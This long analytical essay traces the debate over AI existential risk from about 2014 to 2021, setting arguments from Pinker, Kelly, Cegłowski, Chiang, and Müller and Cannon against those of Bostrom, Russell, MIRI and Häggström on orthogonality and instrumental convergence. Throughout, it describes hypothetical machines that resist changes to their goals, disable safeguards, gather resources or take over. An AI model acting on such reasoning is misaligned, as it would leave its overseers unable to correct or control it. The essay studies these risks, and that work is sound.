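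This answers Pinker's question about why a robot would want to take over, because instrumental convergence gives it a reason that requires no taste for power. But Muehlhauser stated the thesis more strongly than Bostrom had. Bostrom wrote in his book that a machine with such a goal would have a reason, "in many situations", to acquire unlimited resources and, "if possible", to eliminate threats. Muehlhauser wrote in a heading that wiping us out is "the most effective way to satisfy almost any possible goal function". A machine with a reason to wipe us out could have a better reason not to, such as a good chance of losing the fight. Calling it the most effective way implies that the reasons for doing it outweigh the reasons against.

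Muehlhauser also wrote that "taking over the world" was a really good idea for nearly any goal, though it is not among the five instrumental goals in Bostrom's paper. Those five are useful to an agent in very many situations, while trying to take over the world helps only an agent that can succeed. Muehlhauser was writing about superhuman machines and may have assumed they would succeed. But a critic who knew the argument only from this post might have thought that it did predict machines that would try to take over the world.

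Pinker's sentence about alpha males began "The other problem with AI dystopias", so he had already named at least one problem. Muehlhauser's post changed the opening to "[one] problem", properly marking the change with brackets, but it also left out what else Pinker thought was wrong with the dystopias.

Bensinger did better in January 2015, in a long footnote to the post in which MIRI answered Brooks and Searle. He quoted Pinker's whole passage and Bostrom's sentence with its hedges. He agreed with Pinker that intelligence and final goals are independent, but wrote that it does not follow that the *instrumental* goals of different machines are equally unrelated. A machine with the goal of calculating digits of pi and one with the goal of making paperclips may both begin by securing electricity. The footnote is probably the clearest short account of how Bostrom's two theses fit together.

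Bensinger answered Pinker's remark about female lines by saying that nature is violent "not because it is male but because it is inhuman". An invasive species can wipe out its competitors without hating them, by being good at seizing what they need. The comparison is a weak guide to what machines will do, because natural selection favours species that spread and nobody has to build a machine to do the same. Bensinger himself warned against expecting an AI's goals to resemble an animal's.

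### Kevin Kelly's unalterable program

Muehlhauser took his third misconception from Kelly, who later republished his whole comment on his site, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. Kelly had asked AI researchers whether AI's performance was improving exponentially. They could show him exponential growth in the processors and data used, but not in the resulting intelligence, partly because nobody had a measure of it. He concluded that people had decades to adjust, and he said that we would change an AI's algorithms if we disliked its decisions.

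Kelly knew the standard objection, that an AI might reprogram itself so that outsiders could no longer alter it. He replied that "it is unclear how an unalterable program is an advantage to an AI". MIRI answered with Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to keep its final goals intact, so the sand-counting machine would resist a switch to counting shells. Muehlhauser noted an exception for an agent that strongly trusts whoever is changing its goals, but he did not expect a superhuman AI to trust us that strongly.

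That cleared up Kelly's puzzle, but Kelly had partly solved it himself a few sentences later, in a passage Muehlhauser did not quote. Kelly observed that human beings, "except for a few yogis", cannot easily rewrite their own basic mental code. Evolution seems to have made that difficult because easy rewriting is dangerous, and he thought AIs might need "the same self-protection". So he had seen a reason for a mind to resist changes to itself, but he considered a lockout one possibility among many and thought an AI might just as well decide to let anyone change it. Muehlhauser's position is stronger here, since letting anyone rewrite its goal would be a bad plan for nearly any agent that had one. Kelly also doubted that a system could ever make itself impossible to hack, a separate matter that Muehlhauser did not address.

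Kelly also wrote that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision that their creators regretted. Muehlhauser cited the trading firm Knight Capital as a counterexample. In 2012 its faulty software made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. Knight's engineers could change the algorithm afterwards, as Kelly recommended, but that would not recover the money.

### Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"

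Russell joined the Edge conversation after Muehlhauser had posted his reply. He took his title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said in September 1933 that anyone hoping for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "the merest moonshine". A day later, Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction set off by neutrons. Brooks had suggested that dangerous AI was centuries away, and Russell wanted to show how quickly an expert can be proved wrong about what is impossible. The example slightly favors his side, because Szilard did not produce fission in uranium until March 1939, five and a half years after he had the idea.

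Russell was more generous than Muehlhauser about the source of the confusion. He admitted that people had made many unconvincing arguments for AI risk, especially crude uses of Moore's law and stories in which consciousness and evil intent emerge by themselves. He thought many of the contributors were answering those arguments and ignoring Omohundro's and Bostrom's. By his account, Pinker had refuted an argument that some people made but had not addressed the better one.

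His own version has two premises. The objective that people give a machine may not match human values, and any sufficiently capable system will seek survival and resources, as Omohundro had argued. He added a mathematical point. If a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extremes, and one of those may be something people care about.

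An invented example shows why. A program divides 100 litres of water a second between a factory and a river, and its objective counts only the factory's output. If every extra litre raises output even slightly, the program will send all 100 litres to the factory and leave the river dry, even though harming the fish is not part of its objective. An engineer can add a rule that the river must get at least 40 litres. The program will then leave exactly 40, and it will return the water hot if cooling it would reduce output at all, because neither the objective nor the rule covers temperature.

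Russell wanted the field to change its aim from building intelligence to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", but he did not ask for regulation of basic research. He compared this new aim to containment, which fusion researchers treat as part of their subject. In an essay for the 2015 question, excerpted on Edge, he wrote that researchers could start with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behavior. Household robots and self-driving cars would need something like this anyway.

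### What else Pinker argued

Pinker's 2015 essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, repeats the passage about alpha males almost word for word, this time late in a longer argument.

Pinker first doubted that anyone would build a complete artificial mind, because nobody would have a lasting economic reason to. He argued that inventing the car did not require copying the horse, and that a device that predicts epidemics does not need to know how to attract a mate. This objection matters for Bostrom's argument, which depends on a machine of very broad ability. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 overview by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that losing control of an AI would seem to require one with an extremely broad scope, and that narrower systems might transform the world before anyone built one. Bensinger and Bach both expected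 economic pressure to push towards generality, and so far they have been right. Companies found that a single language model able to do many jobs was worth a great deal of money.

On timing, Pinker wrote that human-level AI remained "the standard 15-to-25 years away", the same distance as ever, and that there would be plenty of opportunity to plan. Advocates had made the first point themselves. Armstrong and Sotala had found the same range in their study of old predictions, and Bostrom remarked in his book that the expected date had been receding by a year every year. Muehlhauser, too, had said that he did not think human-level AI likely in the next decade or two. But he thought that making it safe would take several decades of careful preparation, so he wanted the work to start at once. He and Pinker had much the same timeline in mind but disagreed about how much work was needed.

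Pinker thought little needed to be done about AI risk beyond what engineers would do anyway. He called it "bizarre" to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along, using the common sense that went into food processors and table saws. In his view, a system might be so good at one of its programmed goals that it trampled on the others, such as human safety, but only if AI were to "descend upon us faster than we can design fail-safe precautions". He argued that progress was in fact slow and that people would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

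With that condition, Pinker said when he would be wrong. By his own account, the danger depends on whether progress in AI outpaces progress in safety, which is close to what the advocates believed. MIRI had said almost the same thing a few days earlier in its reply to Brooks, writing that it would be little comfort if general AI was 200 years away but safe general AI was 250 years away. Bensinger also gave a reason to expect safety to fall behind. He quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observed that researchers seldom work on securing a new capability until someone has shown that it is possible, and that security brings in no money.

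The first of three further objections to Pinker's food processor comparison is speed. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after the first human-level system, because AI would take over the work of improving AI. If so, decades of slow progress would give engineers a lot of practice on weak machines and very little on dangerous ones. Pinker did not discuss the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's forecast was disputed, however, and Goertzel, among others, had argued against an early takeoff.

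Open Philanthropy supplied the second, arguing that engineers can vouch for a bridge because they understand its materials and know roughly what it will have to bear. They have no comparable way to vouch for a highly capable agent that will act in all sorts of circumstances, and if it learns and thinks much faster than people, trial and error may not keep up with it. Russell supplied the third in his 2015 essay, where he wrote that AI researchers had treated the objective as somebody else's responsibility. If a system made excellent decisions in pursuit of a bad objective, they did not consider that the system's fault. Pinker was relying on the common sense of a profession that, by Russell's account, did not yet regard choosing the objective as its job.

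None of this shows that safeguards must fail. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made Pinker's point in more technical detail in the same collection, and his argument would have served Pinker's readers better than the table saw example. He argued that a runaway process of self-improvement requires a system with four abilities: experimenting on the world, discovering useful simplifications, designing new systems, and granting those systems autonomy and resources. In his view, only the last is dangerous, and engineers already limit the resources of whatever they are testing. He mentioned the objection that a devious system might talk people into giving it more resources, and called that great science fiction.

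AI has progressed much faster since 2015 than Pinker expected, so much of the time he was counting on is gone. It is harder to say how far safeguards have kept pace, and his essay should have started a debate about that.

### The question about disabling safeguards

Pinker asked only after this whether an AI might deliberately disable its safeguards. He wrote, "Why would it want to?" and answered with the passage about alpha males. The advocates' reply from November applies exactly to this question, because the pi machine will produce more digits without a safeguard that would stop it.

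The reply holds only if the machine understands what the safeguard does and can remove it, and if the safeguard is outside its objective, like a switch on the wall. If engineers can make human safety part of the objective, the machine has a reason to leave the safeguard alone. Pinker assumed they would succeed, since he listed human safety among the goals "programmed into" the system, whereas Russell's premise was that nobody yet knew how to write that goal down. The river program also had a safeguard, and complied with it exactly.

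Pinker gave "commandeering energy" as an example of a programmed goal, which suggests that he still had not taken in the idea of instrumental convergence. The main point of Omohundro's paper was that nobody has to program that goal in. Pinker does not name Bostrom or Omohundro in the essay, and he may have finished it before he could have seen MIRI's reply.

After the passage about alpha males, Pinker turned to misuse. He wrote that a malevolent genius might release an army of robots, but would need brilliance, a thirst for mass murder, a perfectly loyal team and a great deal of luck, and that the probabilities of these must be multiplied. He did not apply the same reasoning to accidents, although the probabilities of the premises in Bostrom's argument would also have to be multiplied. Doing so would have raised Goertzel's question of how likely the whole chain was, which would have been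 much harder to answer with a paragraph about pi.

### How the safeguards dropped out

Bensinger's digest of the 2015 essays covered only the 32 by computer scientists and software engineers. He acknowledged that psychology was also highly relevant, but this rule excluded Pinker, and the digest instead referred readers to the footnote about his 2014 comment. An article urging people to take AI seriously, excerpted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), again quoted Pinker's 2014 remark about alpha males. Pinker's allies emphasized the same point. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, introduced the 2015 essay with the passage about alpha males. Pinker himself kept making the point about safeguards, as in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019).

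The selection mattered because funders were reading these exchanges. Open Philanthropy called the arguments in the Lanier conversation "broadly representative" of the case against worrying about AI, and said it found such discussions unconvincing. The comments were a thin sample from which to judge that case, because each was limited to 500 words and some were about a talk on unpaid translators.

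Years later, LessWrong readers were still puzzled by Pinker. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, one admirer of his books was sad that he had debated AI for so long without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence, which was a fair complaint. Another thought he might not have read about the orthogonality thesis.

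## Essays of 2016 and 2017: does intelligence include good judgment?

Pinker treated goals as separate from intelligence, but over the next few years other critics treated them as part of it. They argued that a mind clever enough to be dangerous would have richer aims than making paperclips, or would at least question whether making them was worthwhile. They used "intelligence" to include thinking about one's ends, whereas Bostrom used it to mean skill in choosing means. The orthogonality thesis is false if a powerful machine must have good judgment. But if the critics only meant that a machine without good judgment shouldn't be called intelligent, Bostrom could have accepted their definition and kept his argument.

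### Maciej Cegłowski's idle genius

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* in Zagreb in October 2016. People still share it, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* praised it again in June 2026.

Cegłowski begins by reducing Bostrom's argument to six premises. They are that thinking minds exist, that brains are ordinary matter, that many other kinds of mind are possible, that computers can still get much smaller and faster, that an AI would work at computer speed, and that it would want to improve itself. He says that anyone who accepts all six must expect disaster. But the premises imply only that an AI would become very capable, and none of them concerns what it would do to people. The list omits Bostrom's two theses about goals.

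Cegłowski jokes about a team that builds a robot comedian. Once the robot is good enough to help redesign itself, it spends a weekend doing so. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, and everyone who talks to it dies laughing. When people beg it to stop, it explains that it doesn't care whether they live or die, because its goal is just to be funny. Cegłowski meant this as a caricature that would make his audience resist the idea. But it represents the advocates' argument better than most critics did, because the robot kills people without wishing them harm.

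Cegłowski objects to the orthogonality thesis under the heading "The Argument From Complex Motivations". He states the thesis fairly, as the claim that even very complex beings *can* have simple motivations, and answers that complex minds are "likely to have complex motivations". He thinks the paperclip machine would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips or quarrelling about them online. Like Goertzel, he is arguing about what is likely, which does not refute a claim about what is possible. Cegłowski then adds that complex motivations "may be part of what it even means to be intelligent", which is a claim about how to define intelligence. A machine with simple motivations that turned people into paperclips would be just as dangerous if it did not meet that definition.

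He takes his example of a mind questioning its purpose from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which an inventor builds a robot to pass the butter. The robot asks what its purpose is and stares at its hands in despair when the inventor tells it. The scene works because the robot already wants its life to amount to more than passing butter. A robot without that desire could understand the answer perfectly and do its job without despair.

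Cegłowski's roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, is a harder case. He lay around playing *World of Warcraft* between bong rips. He is good evidence for the orthogonality thesis, because he was brilliant and had a very modest aim, but he is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost every intelligent agent will gather resources and improve itself. Cegłowski suggests that an AI might likewise do nothing except persuade us to bring it brownies.

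Whether such a machine stays harmless depends on how much weight it gives to effort. Suppose the first brownie of the day is worth 1 to it, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and that the effort of persuading someone to fetch one counts as a loss of 0.05. The twentieth brownie is worth exactly the effort, so the machine has no reason to ask for a twenty-first. If effort doesn't count as a loss, it always has a reason to get another brownie. Evolution gave people fatigue and boredom, but a machine would have something like them only if its designers put them in or its training happened to produce them. A company selling an AI to do work has little reason to make it lazy.

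Cegłowski also doubted that intelligence brings much power. His examples were that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of the emus in the 1930s. *Superintelligence FAQ*, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the same year, accepts that a lone human among lions, with nothing to build from, would be torn apart. But a superintelligence would start out in the middle of human civilization, with people to persuade and computer networks to use. People are also easier to persuade than cats. Cegłowski recalls listening to a late-night radio show while driving home through Vermont, and pulling over because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

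In January 2017, MIRI published a point-by-point reply to the talk, Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. Gray separated the arguments about AI from Cegłowski's complaints about the people who believe them. This was necessary because at least half of the talk is about the believers. Cegłowski compares them to visitors in robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO is coming, and says the robes are reason enough to turn them away.

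### Kevin Kelly and the squirrel

Cegłowski had complained that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether a machine could maximise it. Kelly (2017) made this his main argument in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *WIRED*. He wrote that intelligence is many separate abilities, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He thought AIs would be strange in the same way, ahead of us in some respects and behind in others.

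He is right that there is no single scale, but a comparison doesn't require one. In a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that intelligence has many dimensions and says that increasing it means increasing at least one of them without lowering any other. Suppose a squirrel scores 9 for remembering acorns and 0 for arithmetic, and a person scores 2 and 7. Neither is smarter than the other. A machine that scores 10 and 20 is smarter than both because it scores higher on each ability.

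Bostrom's superintelligence has to beat people in nearly every field, but not in all of them. According to Cegłowski, Bostrom lists six things that a machine would have to master to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. If it were far ahead of us in those, weakness in other skills, such as remembering where acorns are buried, would not matter to the argument for AI risk.

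Kelly's better argument is that no single machine will get far ahead in everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. In the version of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his own site, The Technium, he compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. This forecast has aged badly. A single language model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, often doing each better than the specialised programs of 2017 did. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, already questioned his argument and called it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours.

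Kelly also claimed that his opponents believe intelligence can grow without limit, but their argument doesn't depend on that. Cegłowski had stated the premise more accurately six months earlier, when he said that there is probably some natural limit to intelligence but no reason to think human beings are anywhere near it.

Kelly says very little about goals, and what he does say supports Bostrom's view. He places the human mind in a corner of a huge space of possible minds, much as Bostrom does. His list of minds that might exist includes "a general problem-solving mind, but without any self-awareness", whereas Cegłowski thought that a mind able to solve any problem would start to wonder about itself.

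### Ted Chiang, Scott Alexander and insight

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the clearest popular statement of the view that intelligence includes good judgment. His essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which BuzzFeed News published in December 2017, starts with an example from Elon Musk. An AI given the task of picking strawberries keeps improving itself and eventually destroys civilization and covers the Earth in strawberry fields.

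Chiang thought the machine lacked what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition, as when a mentally ill person knows that they are ill. He proposed insight as the best test of whether an AI has reached human-level thought. He wrote that he used to find it odd that these imaginary machines could solve problems no human could, yet could not step back and ask whether what they were doing was "really a good idea". Then he realised that corporations already behave this way. Their managers are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He argued that the superintelligence Silicon Valley had imagined, and feared, behaved like one of its own startups.

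Whether stepping back would change the machine's course depends on what would make something "a good idea" to it. An adult who steps back from a career usually has other things to weigh against it, such as children, health or an old wish to paint. A machine with one final goal has nothing to weigh against that goal. Chiang writes that a superintelligence ought to realise that a planet of strawberry fields isn't in "its or anyone else's best interests". He is right about everyone else's interests, but if the machine cares only about strawberries, the fields are exactly what it wants, and it would reach the same answer however often it stepped back.

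Cegłowski's objection could have supported Chiang's. Reflection changes what people do mostly when their aims conflict, so if capable minds nearly always have many aims, as Cegłowski argued, stepping back might often change their course. The result would still depend on what those aims were. A machine with competing aims of producing strawberries and sugar beet could reflect for a long time without considering people.

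Chiang's comparison with corporations weakens his argument on this point. He describes them as powerful, inventive and good at getting what they pursue, but with "a complete lack of insight". He offers them as proof that the fear of AI is projection, but they are also an example of great capability without good judgment about ends, the combination he had found odd in the strawberry machine. He could answer that corporations are not superintelligent, but then he would have to explain why more intelligence would supply the judgment that their clever employees do not.

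Alexander replied in January 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He liked the comparison with corporations but objected to how Chiang used it. He argued that a future machine could resemble a corporation and still be real, just as fusion reactors are possible even though stars already produce fusion. He objected most strongly to the talk of projection. As a psychiatrist, he had seen amateur therapists hear a woman say that her husband hated their children, decide that she must hate them herself, and later learn that the husband was abusing them. To show how easy it is to invent such explanations, he made up one in which Watson and Crick imagined a molecule of two intertwined strands because they were two men who worked closely together. He also pointed out that the theory of AI risk came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and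 that technology billionaires took it up later.

In his blog post *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018), Häggström called Chiang's conclusion a non sequitur and said he had nothing to add to Alexander's post. Alexander's post decisively answers the argument from projection, and would answer Cegłowski equally well, who had compared believers in AI risk to nine-year-olds in a tent, frightened by their own shadows.

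But Alexander did not address the argument about insight. He quoted Chiang's closing paragraph on insight as though it were part of the psychoanalysis, and left out the earlier passage where Chiang makes insight a test of human-level thought. When a commenter said he hadn't answered the substance of Chiang's essay, Alexander replied that he would once Chiang offered some. The commenter then took Chiang's real argument to be a different one, that the idea of superintelligence is too vague to support any particular forecast. Another reader replied that if a superintelligence might take any of a billion forms, it would be strange to assume that most of them are safe.

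Alexander had already supplied most of an answer to the argument about insight in an aside early in his post. He wrote that Facebook "knows" people value offline friendships, since it is made up of humans who know this, but that it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. A superintelligence would probably be in a similar position. Bensinger made the same argument in his reply to Loosemore, using the genie as his example instead of a company.

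Several commenters defended Chiang on other grounds, saying that his subject was capitalism and that he had used the fear of AI to draw attention to it. That is true of most of the essay. But he also wrote that the fears, though probably sincere, need not "reflect a real threat". He gave two reasons, one about billionaires, which Alexander answered, and one about minds.

### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

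Four years after Chiang's essay, Müller and Cannon turned the same suspicion into a formal objection. They reconstruct the case for existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of the human species, as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

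They think the first premise is true of general intelligence and the second of instrumental intelligence, so the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays better than any human but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and notice that it needs electricity, or that someone could switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this changing the frame and regard it as a mark of general intelligence.

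The critics imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. The advocates assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or plan to rob a bank to bribe its opponent, yet apparently never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. This limit seems arbitrary to the critics. They ask why a system that can work out what is relevant to its situation would not see that questioning its goals is relevant too.

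Chiang needed this argument. It suggests that the same ability lets a mind look beyond the board and look critically at its own ends, so that nobody could build a machine that does the first but can't do the second. The argument doesn't depend on reserving the word "intelligent" for wise machines, which Russell would accuse Pinker of doing.

Their examples support their argument less than they think. They write that a foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, whereas a general must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general who gives up the battle still wants to win the war. She has changed an instrumental goal, as Bostrom expects any competent planner to do. In another example, an adult playing chess with a child loses on purpose so that both enjoy the game. The adult already cared about the child's enjoyment before the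 game, so losing on purpose doesn't show a change in final goals either.

Müller and Cannon also read more into the orthogonality thesis than Bostrom claimed. They say it denies "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", and take it to mean that any goal is as good as any other. Bostrom claimed only that, in principle, nearly any goal could go with nearly any level of intelligence. This is compatible with a machine that could reflect on its goal and keep it, even if we thought the goal appalling.

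Not every advocate had defended the orthogonality thesis only for instrumental intelligence. In his 2013 paper, Armstrong described a human-level AI as one that could match an average person at writing ironic limericks or arguing about religion's place in politics. A superhuman AI would surpass the best humans at nearly everything. These are tests of general ability, though they measure only outward performance, and he argued that a machine with almost any goal could pass them.

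### Häggström's reply

Häggström answered within months that the argument for risk requires only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon had listed four things a defender might say about a superintelligence: that it can't reflect on its goals, that it can but won't, that it will but never revises them, or that it revises them but doesn't act on the result. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever we can, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open whether the machine would often reflect on its final goal, since that may depend on its design.

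He puts most weight on the third. Suppose something prompts a paperclip machine to consider preserving ecosystems instead. To choose, it must rank the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips, so it nearly always keeps its original goal, like the sand-counting machine whose owners now prefer shells.

There are exceptions, in which an AI changes its final goal because doing so serves the old one. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI that values ecosystems captures the paperclip machine, reads its source code and offers it a deal. If the machine refuses to change its goal, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If the machine agrees to value ecosystems instead, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The machine agrees because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström had explored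 such cases with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, where an AI whose goals others can partly observe may gain by changing them in order to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail.

As for the line that seemed arbitrary, Häggström says that "accessible" can mean either that the machine can consider an idea or that it will accept it. The Go machine can certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, all else being equal, but it may not conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad, all else being equal" is also false, and a clever machine will recognize that. The machine keeps a thought about bank robbery because it helps with Go, but an argument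 for caring about something else gives a machine that cares only about Go no reason to change.

This refutes the charge that the argument is invalid. Both premises can use the same notion of intelligence, skill at planning in the whole world and not just on a board, and a planner of that kind can understand ethics as well as it understands bribery. It doesn't establish that anybody will build such a planner. Häggström also says he finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he is inclined to count all of it as instrumental. That makes the orthogonality thesis nearly true by definition. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) says in a footnote that treating intelligence as separable from goals means endorsing the thesis. Müller and Cannon could reply that Häggström has won by choosing the definition, much as advocates complained that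 their critics did.

Häggström also misread them, although they were the most careful of the critics in this group. In his summary, they think an ethically capable machine would surely see how wrong it is to kill everyone and would change its goal to something more benign. They had written that such a machine could reflect on its goal and might revise it. They even said that there were some arguments for human extinction as the best outcome, and that a superintelligence might come to accept them. Of the critics in this group, only Chiang came near to saying that a smart machine would be good. Cegłowski had predicted poems and brownies, and Kelly had predicted alien minds.

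Critics also misread advocates. Müller and Cannon suggested that advocates might need a form of relativism in which nobody can even discuss whether extinction would be bad. Häggström called this "a pretty bad straw man". He said that he doubts there are objective moral truths, yet argues about ethics almost every day.

### Four tests of the theory, and moral facts

Häggström defended Omohundro's and Bostrom's combined theory, but he had also looked for weaknesses in it from four directions three years earlier, in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018).

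Some goals refer to the machine that has them, like Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid, and a few of these are self-defeating. The physicist Max Tegmark also argued, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that making an AI safe may be even harder than it appears, because in physics everything is an arrangement of particles. We state goals in everyday concepts, and a machine that learns more physics than we know may find that a concept in its goal matches nothing. A machine built in 1750 to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning things gave off, would have had this problem by 1800.

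The other two criticisms Häggström considered concerned moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which reason could discover, and the messiness of human motives. The second is an academic version of Cegłowski's complaint. *Häggström on AI motivations and risk* (2019), an interview with Danaher for Philosophical Disquisitions, presents it as a problem with the distinction between final and instrumental goals, which people's actual motives don't fit neatly. Häggström judged all four criticisms "far from conclusive". But he also called the theory tentative, and said that people relied on it because there was no other framework for predicting an AI's goals.

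Moral realism is the most serious of the four, because it could give the paperclip machine the outside standard it lacks. *Superintelligence 9*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, combines it with an objection Bostrom had already tried to answer, that some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them. A forum post, *the domain of orthogonality*, argues that if moral truths motivate in this way, they would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals.

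In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström breaks the objection into three conditions. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and any such agent that does so must be compelled to act on it. He calls these together the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute every part of it, and he is sceptical himself, but he concedes that if all three conditions hold, most of his reasoning about the paperclip machine fails. He had told the biologist Patrik Lindenfors that a machine which gave up paperclips for something worthier would show that paperclips had never been its real goal. This assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute, and he admits that the answer has "a bit of circularity to it".

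His fallback argument is that a risk is only a chance of harm, so someone who is unsure about the Tall Order should lower their estimate of the danger, but not to zero. Suppose each of the three conditions has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is then 12.5%. If the risk would otherwise be 10%, roughly Häggström's own figure for the next hundred years, and the Tall Order would remove it entirely, a risk of 8.75% remains.

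Moral knowledge might not remove the danger entirely. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what would follow if the true morality required maximising pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement for that. Bostrom wonders about a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe goes to this purpose and we keep the Milky Way. So the hope that moral knowledge would protect us has a fourth condition, that the moral facts favour keeping human beings around.

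Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the two sides were describing the ends of a range. A machine that can revise its goals might eventually settle on some and stop changing them. These could be almost any goals if the orthogonality thesis is right, while the Tall Order implies that all sufficiently intelligent machines settle on the same ones. There could also be a moderate number of stable sets of goals, with each machine settling on one close to the goals it started with. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom supposed and more than a moral realist would expect, and they would need to find out which of these sets are good for people and start the machine close to one of those.

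## Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell, 2018–2020: each accuses the other of a straw man

Pinker had argued on Edge that goals are separate from intelligence. He repeated this in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book about human progress, but added an argument that seems to make good behaviour part of what "intelligent" means. Both arguments appear in *We're told to fear robots*, the version of the book's AI pages published in Popular Science.

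Pinker first addresses the "Robopocalypse", in which a superintelligent machine enslaves or exterminates us, as people have done to animals and to weaker societies. He replies, as in his 2015 Edge essay, that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He replaces his remark about AI developing along female lines with the claim that a designed intelligence could just as easily think like a shmoo, a cartoon creature that uses its ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. Bostrom's paper makes a similar point with a machine that counts sand. But Pinker also lists "amassing resources" among the goals that evolution happened to combine with human reasoning, and he does not consider Omohundro's point that resources help with almost any goal.

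Pinker then turns to scenarios in which a machine causes harm by doing what it is told. In one, an AI floods a town while regulating the water behind a dam. The others are the paperclip machine, the dopamine drip, the people in jars and the smiley faces. Loosemore had attacked most of these four years earlier. Pinker calls the scenarios "self-refuting" because he thinks they need two absurd premises. Engineers would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. The AI would have to be clever enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to wreak havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

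The premise about engineers raises a real question, which Pinker and Russell later spent much of their time discussing. The advocates don't need the premise about misunderstanding, because a machine could understand a request perfectly and have no goal of granting it, as Bensinger had explained in 2013. Pinker's next claim doesn't answer this point. He writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on to it, but this is true only of the machine's own goals. A machine with the goals of making paperclips and staples needs intelligence to divide its steel well between them. It can do that perfectly without considering people's welfare, unless somebody has made their welfare one of its goals, and by Pinker's own account intelligence does not supply goals.

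A highly capable system can also make silly mistakes. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, gives the example of a program that was superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. The program apparently never learned that a box pushed into a corner stays there, which human players notice almost at once. A puzzle program is very different from a machine that rewires brains, but the example shows that skill does not guarantee common sense.

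### Torres and the quotations

In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, an essay for *Salon*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2019) accused Pinker of attacking straw men and quoting people out of context. Pinker had quoted Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Torres traced the line to a 1988 essay in which Zencey recalled hoping that a better society would follow the industrial one. When Torres wrote to him, Zencey replied that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context". Pinker's book had also called Zencey, a political economist, an engineer. Pinker took another line, that humanity is "screwed", from a book review by Kai Bird. Bird, who had been writing about nuclear weapons, told Torres that he had not meant that Armageddon was inevitable.

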